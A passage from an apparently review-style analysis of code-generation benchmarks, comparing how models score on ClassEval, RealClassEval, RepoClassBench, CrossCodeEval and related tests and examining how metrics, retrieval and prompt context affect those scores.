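| Instruct-StarCoder | 34.1% | 23.4% | 10.0% |
| SantaCoder | 14.6% | 27.3% | 10.0% |
| InCoder | 15.9% | 21.4% | 6.0% |
| PolyCoder | 6.1% | 14.6% | 3.0% |

SantaCoder, InCoder and PolyCoder did better on ClassEval's methods than on HumanEval, although Du and colleagues, who reported these results, write that all the models did worse. The small models in Yu and colleagues' experiments likewise scored higher on CoderEval than on HumanEval, and the reason may again be that practical code often needs less algorithmic skill.

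WizardCoder (15 billion parameters) solved about four times as many HumanEval problems as SantaCoder (1.1 billion), but only one more ClassEval class. Du and colleagues conclude that skill at writing functions isn't equivalent to skill at writing classes.

With 100 classes, a score of 10% has a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 17%, so ClassEval could easily miss a real difference between WizardCoder and SantaCoder. With five attempts per class, WizardCoder solved 23 classes and SantaCoder still only 10. WizardCoder also got more individual methods right. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 ranked first and second on both benchmarks, so HumanEval identified the strongest models, but it was much less informative about the models below them.

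### How much of the drop is arithmetic

GPT-4 solved 85.4% of HumanEval's functions but 37.0% of ClassEval's classes, for two reasons. ClassEval's methods were harder for it than HumanEval's functions, and a class fails if any one of its methods fails. The second reason would lower the score even if the methods were no harder.

Suppose a model gets each method right with probability p, independently of the others. It then gets all n methods of a class right with probability pⁿ. With GPT-4's HumanEval score and the average number of methods per class, this gives:

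0.854^4.12 ≈ 0.52

So GPT-4 would have got about 52% of the classes right if ClassEval's methods had been as easy for it as HumanEval's functions. On this estimate, about 33 of the 48 points lost come from scoring whole classes instead of single functions.

When Du and colleagues drew five random samples per task, GPT-4 got 62.8% of methods and 37.6% of classes right. If its success on each method had been independent of the others, it would have got only about 15% of classes right (0.628^4.12, with an average of 4.12 methods per class). Its failures must therefore cluster, with several wrong methods in some classes and none in others.

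This is to be expected, partly because some classes are easier than others. A misunderstanding of a shared field can also break every method that uses it, and a faulty helper method can break the methods that call it. Five attempts raised GPT-4's score only from 37.6% to 42.0%, which suggests that it tended to fail the same classes repeatedly, though the low-randomness setting probably made the attempts similar.

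Clustering changes the estimate of how much the larger unit matters. A class score of 37.6% is what we would expect if each class had about 2.1 methods that succeeded or failed independently. If failures clustered to the same degree at a method score of 85.4%, GPT-4 would get about 0.854^2.1 ≈ 72% of classes right. The larger unit would then account for only about 14 of the 48 points, and the harder methods for the other 35 or so. This second estimate is probably closer because it uses the observed clustering, but nobody knows whether failures would cluster the same way at a much higher success rate.

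Both estimates are also approximate because they use the average number of methods for every class, which makes the independent prediction too low. If half the classes had two methods and half had six, a 62.8% method score would predict that 23% of classes pass, compared with 16% if every class had four. This is still far below 37.6%. The estimates also leave out the class-level tests, which can fail a class whose methods all pass separately. Finally, they depend on how methods are counted. ClassEval-Pro (Chen et al.) counts 4.97 per ClassEval class, perhaps because it includes constructors. With that number, the two independent predictions fall from 52% to 46% and from 15% to 10%.

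The methods may have been harder because code that depends on other code is more difficult to write, as Du and colleagues suggest. A comparison within ClassEval gives this some support, since all the models did best on methods that call no other method of the class. On average, the models correctly wrote about 28% of the methods that call one other method, and the same share of those that call two. But the methods that call others may also be longer or more complicated, so dependence may not be the whole explanation.

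### Later models on the same hundred classes

*Evaluating Software Process Models for Multi-Agent Class-Level Code Generation* (Shafin, Rafi and colleagues, late 2025) tested three relatively light models with holistic generation, and all three still got fewer than half of the classes right under ClassEval's strict rule. DeepSeek-V3 got 75% of the methods and 46% of the classes right, and GPT-4o-mini got 69% and 35%. Claude 3.5 Haiku got only 37% and 21%, but about half of its classes failed with an undefined name, so a simple problem such as missing imports may have lowered its score.

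Failures cluster here as well. If they were independent, DeepSeek-V3 would solve 31% of classes and GPT-4o-mini 21%, 14 or 15 points below their actual scores.

Shafin and colleagues also had each model act in turn as requirements engineer, architect, developer and tester. The developer could revise the code up to three times after seeing the tester's results. This process made two of the three models worse. DeepSeek-V3 fell to 32% of classes and GPT-4o-mini to 21%, while Claude 3.5 Haiku rose by one class. The tester wrote its own tests, so a mistaken test could lead the developer to change correct code.

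### ClassEval-Pro

Chen and colleagues built ClassEval-Pro as a successor to ClassEval, partly because ClassEval was small and dated from 2023. They constructed its 300 tasks largely automatically. They collected Python classes from GitHub repositories created since January 2025 and kept those that had at least five methods and needed only the standard library. After further checks, 383 of 1,114 classes remained.

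A language model then combined classes into new ones. Some combinations stay within one subject, such as a linked list and a stack merged into a `LinkedStack`. Of the 300 tasks, 233 cross subjects, such as a database query builder combined with a game player's inventory. A model wrote tests for each new skeleton, and three models judged whether the tests matched it. A task went forward only if at least two of the three models gave it full marks. Another model then wrote the reference solution, which had to pass every test, and the tests had to cover at least 90% of its lines. Human experts checked the final descriptions.

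This procedure takes far less effort than 500 hours of manual work, and the resulting classes did not exist before. But a cross-subject class may be an odd thing to write. The procedure also removes any task that the solution-writing model couldn't solve, which may exclude the hardest ones.

The classes average 118 lines and about nine methods, roughly twice as many methods as in ClassEval. The table gives the share of classes that each of five models from 2025 got right in one attempt. Two new strategies begin by working out which methods depend on which. Bottom-up generation then starts with the methods that others rely on, while top-down generation leaves them until last.

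| Model | Holistic | Incremental | Compositional | Top-down | Bottom-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-480B | 45.6% | 37.9% | 13.5% | 45.3% | 46.3% |
| Kimi-K2 | 45.1% | 32.7% | 21.7% | 44.5% | 31.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.7% | 45.4% | 1.3% | 48.4% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 40.5% | 38.3% | 7.5% | 35.3% | 38.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 27.9% | 20.9% | 17.7% | 34.7% | 37.3% |

The score of 45.6% is the best result for holistic generation, while the best with any strategy was Gemini 2.5 Pro's 48.4%. With 300 tasks, the margin of error is about five or six points either way, so the three leading models are effectively tied. Surprisingly, GPT-5.1 came last, behind the much smaller Qwen3-30B. Chen and colleagues attribute this to weaker planning of the whole class, which is consistent with GPT-5.1's gain of more than nine points from bottom-up generation. A simpler cause, such as the format of its answers,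 could also have contributed.

Models score much higher on individual methods than on whole classes. With holistic generation, Qwen3-480B got 84.2% of the methods right, almost the same as GPT-4's score on HumanEval in 2023, but fewer than half of its classes passed. Only about 20% would have passed if its successes had been independent, so the correct methods were strongly clustered within classes.

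As in 2023, the best strategy depended on the model. Holistic generation worked best for Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-30B and came within a point of the best strategy for Qwen3-480B. Bottom-up generation helped GPT-5.1 most, but Kimi-K2's share of correct classes was nearly 14 points lower with it than with holistic generation. Incremental generation beat holistic generation only for Gemini 2.5 Pro, by less than a point.

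Compositional generation did very poorly in ClassEval-Pro, but this version of the strategy provides less context than Du and colleagues' version. The model writes the imports, the class definition and each method separately, without seeing the other parts. In one failure, the constructor stored a session number as `_session_id` and another method looked for `session_id`. With this strategy, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 80.5% to 8.0% of methods and from 44.7% to 1.3% of classes. The model was the same, so nearly all of that loss must come from how the strategy divided the work and what each prompt left out.

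### Classes from real projects

All of these classes were designed as test problems. In *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks*, Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025) instead built RealClassEval from 400 classes in open-source Python projects. They removed every method body and gave the model the remaining signatures and docstrings. Half of the classes come from projects created after 31 March 2025 and half from an older collection that models had probably seen in training, but scores on the two halves were almost the same.

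Seven models, including GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, averaged 84% to 89% "correctness" on ClassEval but only about 25% to 34% on the real classes.

Rahman and colleagues' range of 84% to 89% isn't directly comparable with DeepSeek-V3's 46% in Shafin and colleagues' study, because the two studies measure different things. Rahman and colleagues define "correctness" as the share of tests that a class passes, averaged over all classes. A class that passes nine of its ten tests counts as 90% in their average but fails under ClassEval's rule. Their range therefore doesn't mean that models write more than four in five ClassEval classes correctly. On the real classes, the share that passed every test can't be higher than the average, so it was at most about a third.

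The tests also differ in coverage. Rahman and colleagues generated them with Pynguin, a program that searches for inputs that exercise as many branches as possible. The tests covered 93.2% of branches in ClassEval's classes but only 58.7% in the real ones. Rahman and colleagues also checked 78 of the real classes' test suites by hand and found that 88.5% contained at least one explicit check of a result, type or state. This doesn't show that the checks capture what the original programmer intended. Errors in the untested branches would go unnoticed, and a correct class could fail because a test relies on an incidental detail of the original class.

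Even so, the gap of about 50 points or more is too large to dismiss. It can't come from needing more methods to work at once, because the measure gives partial credit and the real classes average 2.5 methods in the older half and 3.7 in the newer, fewer than ClassEval's. The important question is whether the models failed because real classes are harder to write or because the prompt left out necessary information.

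One method in `SubdomainMiddleware`, one of the real classes, returns the web domain for a request. Its whole body is a call to `get_domain()`, a function defined outside the class. The skeleton gives the method's name and describes what it returns but doesn't mention `get_domain()`, so a model could write a reasonable method that finds the domain another way and still fail the tests.

Hidden field names cause a similar problem. *OPENCLASSGEN* (Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab, 2026) shows a class skeleton for managing threads that also omits the constructor's body. The original constructor creates a field called `threads`, but the model sees only a docstring saying that the method initialises the object. A model that named the field `_threads` could write a good class and still fail a test that looked for `threads`. ClassEval avoids this problem by showing the model the constructor's fields.

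Rahman and colleagues tried to rule out missing context as the main cause. They divided the classes by coupling, the number of other classes each one uses, and found a similar gap among classes with low coupling. The gap also remained when they adjusted for test coverage. But their analysis describes coupling as a property of the generated code. If they divided the classes by that measure, the low-coupling group could include classes that needed project context, because a model that doesn't know about a project's classes won't use them.

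They concede that their analysis can't separate the difficulty of writing a class from the effect of the missing repository, since every real class in the study was presented without that context. They write that part of the gap "likely reflects the absence of contextual information" and that models with access to the repository may do better. Their results are good evidence that a bare skeleton is often not enough to reproduce a real class, but much weaker evidence about how well models write classes in ordinary use.

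### Docstrings and similar examples

Rahman and colleagues tested each real class with its full docstrings, a random part of them, and none. Compared with partial or no docstrings, full docstrings raised the average pass rate by 0.15 to 3.13 points, depending on the model and the comparison. Only two of the 28 comparisons were statistically significant.

Descriptions may still matter. A docstring usually explains what a method does without naming the private functions it calls, so it can't supply those names when the skeleton lacks them. Understanding a method's purpose would also add little to a model's score if the tests mostly check types and attributes.

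Rahman and colleagues also tried retrieval on the newer classes, adding the two most similar classes from the older half of the benchmark to the prompt. With partial docstrings, five of the seven models improved significantly, by 4.2 to 6.9 points. No model improved significantly with full docstrings or without docstrings. They conclude that examples help most when documentation is incomplete, because it indicates roughly what to write but leaves out the details.

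On average, retrieval helped about as much with partial docstrings (4.25 points) as with none (3.58 points), and the study had too little statistical power to detect small effects reliably. The difference is clearer with full docstrings, where the gain was 1.55 points. The retrieved examples came from other projects, so they could show a model how somebody else wrote a similar class but couldn't supply the definition of `get_domain()`.

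ClassEval's complete descriptions are unusual, judging by the same team's larger collection of 324,843 classes from open-source Python projects. Only about 20% of these classes have a docstring for the class and all its methods, and 36% have no docstrings. The median class has one method and 24 lines. On a sample of 300 of these classes, three models passed an average of 33% of the automatically generated tests, close to the earlier result. This sample has the same weakness as RealClassEval because its skeletons and tests came from the same kind of procedure.

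### Putting the repository back

RepoClassBench supplies the context that RealClassEval leaves out. In *Class-Level Code Generation from Natural Language Using Iterative, Tool-Enhanced Reasoning over Repository*, Deshpande, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) collected 130 Java, 97 Python and 60 C# classes. Every class uses code from elsewhere in its repository, and the project's own tests check the generated version. In older projects, the researchers renamed most functions, classes and variables so that models couldn't just recall the original code.

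The model writes the class from an English description that GPT-4 generated. GPT-4 wrote the detailed version from the whole class and the sketchy version from the signatures and docstrings, without the method bodies. The table gives GPT-4's success on the Python classes, counting a class as a success only if it passes all its tests.

| What GPT-4 could use | Detailed description | Sketchy description |
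|---|---|---|
| The description only | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Test results, with repeated attempts | 8.4% | 5.7% |
| Passages retrieved from the repository | 17.0% | 11.0% |
| Repeated retrieval, guided by its own draft | 23.5% | 18.0% |
| Search tools, test results and repeated attempts | 29.4% | 19.2% |

GPT-4 solved almost nothing without the repository. Repeated retrieval, without test results, raised its score on the detailed descriptions from 1.2% to 23.5%. Test results without repository code helped much less, because they could show that a name was wrong but not what the right name was. For the 29.4% in the last row, GPT-4 could revise its code after running the same tests that determined the result, so this isn't an ordinary first-attempt score.

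The RealClassEval study uses RepoClassBench's results to suggest that richer context doesn't remove the basic difficulty of writing classes. It gives RepoClassBench's baseline for Python as 24% to 34%, close to its own results without repository code. RepoClassBench's published table doesn't support that argument, because the baseline without repository code is about 1% and GPT-4 reached the twenties only with retrieval. The RealClassEval study does caution that its tests and tasks aren't comparable with RepoClassBench's. It also counts partial success, which RepoClassBench's main score doesn't.

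The kind of context a model receives also matters. Many repositories contain several similar classes, which a model can adapt and ordinary retrieval is good at finding. When Deshpande and colleagues removed close relatives of the target class from the Java repositories, the score for repeated retrieval fell from 54.7% to 42.3% on the detailed descriptions. GPT-4 still solved 72.3% with tools that look up specific definitions and suggest imports. A developer adding a new kind of class may have no similar class to copy, but the project will still contain the definitions the new class needs.

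## CrossCodeEval and statements that depend on another file

CoderEval, DevEval and RepoClassBench run the model's code, so their builders needed projects that still work and have usable tests. CrossCodeEval compares text instead, so its projects didn't have to meet either condition. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2023) built *CrossCodeEval* from 1,002 GitHub repositories, compared with 115 in DevEval. It has 9,928 examples in four languages: 3,356 in TypeScript, 2,665 in Python, 2,139 in Java and 1,768 in C#.

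In each CrossCodeEval example, the model gets a file up to the cursor and has to finish the statement, which always uses a class, method or variable from another file in the project. Python prompts average 91 lines, and the answers average 13 tokens and nearly always fit on one line. Unlike HumanEval, CrossCodeEval gives no description of the task, so the model has to infer the developer's intent from the code above the cursor. This is close to what autocomplete does in an editor.

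### Finding lines that need another file

In one example, the model has to complete a line in a test file for a class called `CaseConverter`, which is defined in another file. Given only the test file, CodeGen used the method name `convert_camel_to_snake`, which is suggested by the name of the test function. The correct name is `camel_to_snake`, and CodeGen used it when the prompt included the class.

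Ding and colleagues found such lines automatically. They replaced each import from the same project with an empty class of the same name, then ran Pylint, a static analysis tool for Python. Pylint reported that `CaseConverter` had no member called `camel_to_snake`, which means the file gets this name from elsewhere in the project. For the other three languages, they used compiler errors in much the same way.

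If a name appeared several times in a file, CrossCodeEval kept only the first occurrence, because a model could copy the later ones from the lines above. It then cut the line at a random point before the name, so the model often has to write more than the name.

The Python check detects only missing members, so it can miss calls to functions imported by name. In the lending library, `desk.py` imports `next_open_day` by name and calls it directly. Replacing `next_open_day` with an empty class would not cause a missing-member error, so this call wouldn't become an example. It would become one if the file used `import rules` and then called `rules.next_open_day(...)`. The TypeScript version also removes the import and detects names that the compiler can't find, so it catches both kinds of call.

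The projects are small, with between 10 and 50 source files each, so the right definition is easier to find than it would be among thousands of files. Each project has at least three stars on GitHub. Ding and colleagues chose projects dating from March to June 2023 so that existing models would not have trained on them.

### What the filters removed

Ding and colleagues dropped examples if the prompt was very short, if the answer was under 3 or over 30 tokens, or if the answer appeared word for word in another file of the project. Together with deduplication, these filters removed 15% to 20% of the examples. Excluding repeated answers makes the benchmark harder than ordinary work, where developers often write a line that already exists somewhere else.

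To exclude statements that a model can guess from the current file, CrossCodeEval also removed every example that StarCoderBase-1B, a small open model, completed exactly from the prompt. These were fewer than 10% of the examples. Two annotators then checked each of 150 examples in Python and Java. They judged that nearly all the answers contained a name from another file and that only about 2% were predictable from the current file.

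The StarCoder filter makes some scores misleading. Without code from other files, StarCoderBase-1B gets 0.19% of the Python examples right, while CodeGen-350M, about a third of its size, gets 2.70%. With retrieved code, StarCoderBase-1B leads by 8.18% to 6.98%. The filter causes StarCoderBase-1B's near-zero starting score, so the model's fortyfold gain is a poor measure of how much retrieval helps.

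The filter may also lower the scores of larger models from the same family, since related models can probably solve many of the same examples. StarCoderBase-3B scored slightly below CodeGen-2.7B without retrieval (4.77% to 4.92%) but two points above it with retrieval. This is consistent with the filter having removed some examples that StarCoderBase-3B could solve easily, though StarCoder's ability to read longer prompts may also have helped it with retrieval. Any effect of the filter was too small to change the order of the largest models, as the largest StarCoder beat the largest CodeGen even without retrieval.

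Ding and colleagues filtered out statements that a model could complete from the current file, so a low score without other files is partly a result of that filter. The score doesn't measure how often a developer's next line depends on another file.

### Exact match, edit similarity and identifier match

CrossCodeEval reports exact match, edit similarity and identifier match. Edit similarity is usually 1 minus the ratio of character changes to the length of the longer text. For identifier match, Ding and colleagues extract the names from the generated and reference statements, in order, and compare the two lists.

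A completion scores an exact match if its list of names is the same as the original's, and it can earn partial credit through an F1 score. F1 combines precision, the share of the model's names that are in the original, with recall, the share of the original's names that the model wrote. *Enhancing Repository-Level Code Completion with Reinforcement Learning in Real-World Scenarios* (2026) still uses these measures. *Better Call Grep* (2026) ignores the order of the names, so its identifier scores are not quite comparable.

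As with the `incr_list` answers, partial credit can favour a wrong completion over a correct one. Ding and colleagues illustrate retrieval with a banking program that reads an integer `amount` to deposit, then calls code in another file with `SCF.Transaction(mydb, acc_no, amount)`. Replacing `amount` with `int(amount)` doesn't change what the program does, and scores 88% on edit similarity and 91% on identifier F1. Using `-amount` would presumably withdraw the money, yet it scores 97% on edit similarity and 100% on identifier F1. Both completions score zero on exact match.

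Exact match rejects some correct statements but doesn't accept wrong ones, so a model with 20% exact match got at least 20% of the statements right. Edit similarity gives no such minimum. StarCoderBase-1B had an edit similarity of 55% in Python, although almost none of its statements matched the reference exactly.

### The 2023 results

Ding and colleagues tested each model with three kinds of prompt. The first contained only the current file. To build the second, they divided the project's other files into ten-line pieces and searched them with BM25, a standard sparse retrieval method. The query was the last ten lines before the cursor, and the prompt included the five best matches, up to 512 tokens. The third was built the same way, but its query also included the correct answer.

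| Model | Language | Current file only | With retrieved code | Search includes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-15.5B | Python | 8.82% | 15.72% | 21.01% |
| StarCoder-15.5B | Java | 9.96% | 17.48% | 19.92% |
| StarCoder-15.5B | TypeScript | 6.35% | 8.31% | 11.02% |
| StarCoder-15.5B | C# | 4.47% | 13.57% | 20.08% |
| CodeGen2.5-7B | Python | 7.73% | 14.52% | 19.17% |
| GPT-3.5 | Python | 4.88% | 10.77% | 15.72% |
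| GPT-3.5 | Java | 12.30% | 19.12% | 22.72% |

Retrieval raised exact match for every model in every language. In Python, StarCoderBase-1B with retrieved code came within a point of StarCoder-15.5B without it, so retrieval helped about as much as a very large increase in model size. Partial-credit measures didn't always improve as well. In TypeScript, StarCoder-15.5B's edit similarity fell from 51% to 45% with retrieved code, even though more of its completions were exactly right.

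GPT-3.5 did worse than StarCoder in Python, which is surprising because it had solved about twice as many HumanEval problems as Instruct-StarCoder in Du and colleagues' experiments. GPT-3.5 may have been worse at using project code, or, as a chat model, it may have been less likely to continue a half-written line in exactly the original style. But it beat StarCoder in Java, so neither explanation fully accounts for the results.

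### Searching with the answer

No real tool could use the third kind of prompt, because building it requires the answer the tool is meant to find. Ding and colleagues present the result as an estimate of the best their retrieval method could achieve. It isn't a true maximum, because the search can still miss the relevant definition, a ten-line piece can cut a function in half, and the model can use the retrieved code incorrectly.

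Better retrieval has since passed this estimate. *CARET* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested StarCoder-7B with DraCo, which follows the imports and the flow of data through a file to find the definitions a statement will need. Without any help from the answer, the model got 30.3% of the Python statements exactly right, compared with the ceiling of 18.95% that Ding and colleagues estimated for the StarCoder model of that size. The two teams used different subsets and slightly different scoring, but their scores without retrieval were almost the same (7.0% and 6.8%), so most of the difference probably comes from the retrieval.

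When Ding and colleagues added the correct answer to the search query, 468 of StarCoder-15.5B's Python completions went from wrong to right and 327 went from right to wrong. They take this as a sign that results depend heavily on retrieval quality and that models use long context imperfectly.

The count of 327 looks doubtful, though. StarCoder got 419 examples right with the ordinary search and 560 with the answer-assisted one. If the two sets of correct answers were unrelated, they would share about 88 examples (419 × 560 / 2,665). The published counts imply an overlap of 92 (419 − 327). In Java, both figures are 74.

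It is implausible that the same model's successes on the same statements would overlap no more than they would by chance, because some statements are much easier than others. The most likely explanation is that the comparison paired the wrong examples, for instance because two files of results were in different orders. This mistake would not change the totals, so the net gain of 141 examples would still hold. But the 327 losses are weak evidence that better retrieval often turns correct answers into wrong ones.

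The choice of search method had little effect in Python, where StarCoder-15.5B scored 15.72% with BM25 and, with two dense retrievers, 15.87% (UniXCoder) and 16.47% (an OpenAI model). The differences were larger in C#, where StarCoder scored 15.39% with the OpenAI model, 13.57% with BM25 and 11.93% with UniXCoder.

Wu, Jahangirova and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Chunking Affect Retrieval-Augmented Code Completion?*, found something similar with newer retrievers. Switching between them changed CrossCodeEval scores by at most 2.2 points. Raising the limit on code from other files from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens increased scores from about 25% to about 30% for three of the four ways of dividing up files. Ding and colleagues' limit of 512 tokens probably lowered their scores considerably.

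### RepoEval and RepoBench

Researchers most often pair CrossCodeEval with RepoEval, another 2023 benchmark. RepoEval covers only Python, but its tasks range from completing a line or an API call to completing a whole function body. Wu and colleagues used 1,600 line tasks and 1,600 API-call tasks. Ding and colleagues object that RepoEval's 16 repositories are mostly academic projects and that some of them are in common training datasets.

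RepoEval's lines are also much easier to complete from the current file. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, models without retrieval got an average of 43.8% of RepoEval's lines exactly right, compared with 9.1% on CrossCodeEval. With retrieval and the best method of splitting files, the averages rose to 56.9% and 28.4%. The two benchmarks were tested on different sets of models, but CrossCodeEval's filters probably explain much of the gap. CrossCodeEval is the better test of whether a model can use another file, though RepoEval may better show how well it completes ordinary lines of code.

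RepoBench covers next-line completion in Python and Java, and it can score the search for relevant code separately from the completion. It also scores completions by comparing text. *Green AI* (2026), a study of code completion, ran tests for a benchmark of self-contained problems but not for RepoBench. Running RepoBench's code would have required resolving each repository's dependencies and building complete software systems.

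### Scores since 2024

Model developers soon adopted CrossCodeEval, but with different settings. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) allows up to 12,800 tokens of code from other files, 25 times Ding and colleagues' limit, and reports edit similarity and identifier F1 instead of exact match. *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024) allows 2,048 tokens and reports exact match.

The table shows how these choices affect the Python exact-match score of a single model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, an open model from 2023.

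| Code from other files | Source | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| None | Wang and colleagues | 9.5% |
| BM25 search | Wang and colleagues | 18.0% |
| Overlapping pieces of files, up to 2,048–8,192 tokens | Wu and colleagues | 29.9% |
| DraCo, which follows imports and data flow | Wang and colleagues | 38.2% |
| CARET, which also chooses among several samples | Wang and colleagues | 39.6% |
| Ready-made BM25 results, up to 2,048 tokens | *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* | 41.1% |

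The same model can therefore score from 9.5% to 41.1%. Part of the difference comes from the examples used and part from the prompt. Wang and colleagues used 2,124 of the 2,665 Python examples, while Wu and colleagues used 1,937 because the repositories or commits for the other 27% are no longer public. Wang and colleagues also showed the model only the code before the cursor, while Wu and colleagues included the code after it, a format known as fill-in-the-middle.

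BM25 produced both the 18.0% and the 41.1%, which is odd. *Seed-Coder* (2025) contains a likely explanation. It also limits code from other files to 2,048 tokens, and it states that its search results came from the setting that includes the answer. It uses the Qwen team's evaluation code and reuses the published Qwen scores where they exist, so those scores probably come from the same setting, although the Qwen report mentions only the benchmark's official search results. If so, the most widely copied CrossCodeEval scores are higher than a user of these models could expect with the same search.

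The newest scores are in *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Its code completion section gives no context length or retrieval method, but its scores for older models are identical to those Qwen reported, so the settings are probably the same.

| Model | Year | Python | Java | TypeScript | C# |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 2024 | 49.2% | 56.4% | 54.9% | 68.0% |
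| Seed-Coder-8B | 2025 | 49.5% | 52.6% | 50.5% | 62.0% |
| IQuest-Coder-V1-40B | 2026 | 49.0% | 57.9% | 61.9% | 63.4% |

Yang and colleagues report an average of 57.8% for their model, IQuest, against 57.1% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They seem to have weighted IQuest's average by the number of examples in each language, which they didn't do for the other models. With equal weights for each language, IQuest's average is about 58%. Either way, the improvement since 2024 is small and comes mostly from TypeScript.

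Python scores have not improved. Mistral's Codestral-22B scored 49.3% in 2024, so four models with between 8 and 40 billion parameters are within half a point of one another. This could be a coincidence, or it may mean that the other half of the statements are nearly impossible to reproduce from these prompts, because the search missed the definition or the developer made an arbitrary choice. Ding and colleagues' annotators found some arbitrary choices, such as a line that prints "Available scripts:".

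Other low scores probably reflect the format more than the model. StarCoder2-7B gets 10.9% in Python in the Qwen report, and the later reports repeat that number. Wu and colleagues measured an average of 26.9% for the same model when they retrieved overlapping pieces of files, even though their search didn't use the answer. They also found that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Seed-Coder-8B and Qwen3.5-9B all scored between 2% and 3% without retrieval, while the older DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B scored 10.4%. They suspected that the three newer models were poor at the benchmark's style of completion and left them out of their CrossCodeEval experiments.

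The Qwen report gives HumanEval and CrossCodeEval scores for seven models other than StarCoder2, with about 7 to 33 billion parameters, and their order is almost the same on both benchmarks. Only DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B change places. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite scores lower on HumanEval (40.9% to 47.6%) but higher on CrossCodeEval (47.8% to 45.6%). For these seven models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, HumanEval scores were a decent guide to which would be better at using another file.

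It is unknown whether that holds for the best current models. Yang and colleagues list HumanEval scores for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, but their CrossCodeEval table contains only open models. Academic studies use even older models. The newest one in Wang and colleagues' October 2026 paper dates from early 2024.

### Comparing text or running the code

There are strong practical reasons to compare text instead of running the code. For CrossCodeEval, running it would mean building 1,002 projects in four languages and finding a test that reaches each statement. *Structure-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining for Code* (2025) calls it impractical to collect and run tests from arbitrary repositories at scale. When Li and colleagues built DevEval, they found that most code doesn't have such tests. A benchmark that runs code has to leave out untested code, which may differ from well-tested code.

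Wang and colleagues add that exact match is a reasonable test for a single statement because there are far fewer ways to write a statement than a function. Consistent with this, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B exactly matched 76.1% of RepoEval's lines and only 13.6% of its function bodies. But longer code is also harder to get right, so some of that drop must come from incorrect code.

*YABLoCo* (Valeev, Garaev and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of score on 215 C and C++ functions from four large projects. Without any project code in the prompt, GPT-4 had a pass@10 of 30.4% but an exact match score of 2.3%. Text scores can also barely change when pass@10 improves. When CodeLlama-13B received the functions that the reference solution calls, its pass@10 rose from 17.3% to 29.4%, while exact match went from 0.3% to 0.4% and edit similarity from 48.6% to 50.0%.

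These results make exact match a poor measure for functions. It is less of a problem for CrossCodeEval, where the answer is usually one line, but nobody seems to have measured how many of the rejected completions would work. Identifier match, which requires all the names to be right and in order, gives some indication. With ordinary retrieval, StarCoder-15.5B scored 15.7% on exact match and 24.8% on identifier match for the Python statements. The nine-point difference consists of completions with the right names but different text. Some are probably harmless variations, such as different quotation marks, and others are probably mistakes like `-amount`.

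Wu and colleagues defend exact match because it ranks their methods in the same order as another measure, how much of the original line a completion reproduces before the first mismatch. But both measures compare text, so their agreement doesn't show that either one tracks whether the code works.

Running the code takes setup and time, and it can give wrong results. Valeev and colleagues needed a separate container for each generated function, and the tests for just four projects took up to several hours on one machine. A lucky guess can also pass the tests. In one CrossCodeEval example, the model's most common answer was `get_by_id(1)`, while the original was `get_by_id(order1.id)`. If the order in a test had the ID 1, both would pass, whereas exact match correctly rejects the guess.

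Exact match is good enough for comparing two search methods with the same model, since both methods lose roughly the same share of correct but differently written answers. It is much less suitable for comparing models, because a model can lose points for its style. The gap between a CrossCodeEval score of 49% and a HumanEval score above 90% also doesn't show how much harder project code is, since only HumanEval scores code by whether it works.

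## Experiments that change only the context the model sees

Running the same model on the same task with two different prompts can show whether a failure came from information missing from the prompt or from the model misusing the information it was given. A failure with both prompts is still hard to interpret, because the second prompt may also have been incomplete.

The DevEval experiment, CrossCodeEval's comparison of three prompt settings and RealClassEval's retrieval test all changed only the context the model saw. REPOCOD's leaderboard, however, lists each model with only one source of context. Newer experiments also vary which code the model sees, how much of it, and whether that code existed when the developer wrote the function.

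### Searching with a first draft

Most retrieval methods search the repository with the code just before the cursor, which may have little in common with the definitions that the next lines need. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *RepoCoder*, let the model write a draft first and then search again with the draft. Their method has four steps:

1. It cuts the repository's files into overlapping windows, which are 50 lines long for function bodies and 20 lines long for shorter completions.
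2. It compares the last lines before the cursor with every window. The similarity score is the number of distinct tokens that the two passages share, divided by the number of distinct tokens in either.
3. It puts up to ten of the most similar windows into the prompt, followed by the unfinished code, and the model writes a draft.
4. It searches again with a query that combines the end of the unfinished code with the start of the draft. The model then writes a new answer, which can serve as the next draft.

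Suppose a model drafts `return start + timedelta(days=14)` for `due_date`. The draft is wrong, but `timedelta` and `days` also appear in `next_open_day`, so the second search is more likely to find `rules.py`, which contains both the loan period and the Sunday rule. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the model first called a function with plausible but incorrect parameters. The second search used this draft to find the function's signature, and the model corrected the call.

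GPT-3.5 completed 40.56% of RepoEval's single lines exactly right when it saw only the current file. Adding code found by one ordinary search raised this to 55.31%. A second search, with the model's draft completion as the query, raised it only to 56.81%, so most of the gain came from the first search. Using the correct answer as the query gave 57.75%, only slightly better than the draft. The method helps little in repositories with little duplicated code, because it looks for similar passages and doesn't follow imports to definitions.

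### PolyCodeEval

In October 2026, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PolyCodeEval*, tried RepoCoder with much stronger models. Their benchmark has 2,590 tasks from 58 open-source repositories in Python, Java, JavaScript, Go and C++. The tasks come in four sizes:

- 58 whole repositories, which a coding agent writes from a description
- the same 58 repositories, with a skeleton of files and signatures to fill in
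- 150 files, averaging 898 lines
- 2,324 functions, averaging 29 lines

A task passes only if the code builds and passes all the relevant tests. Every size uses the same repositories, which avoids the common problem of comparing benchmarks that draw on different projects.

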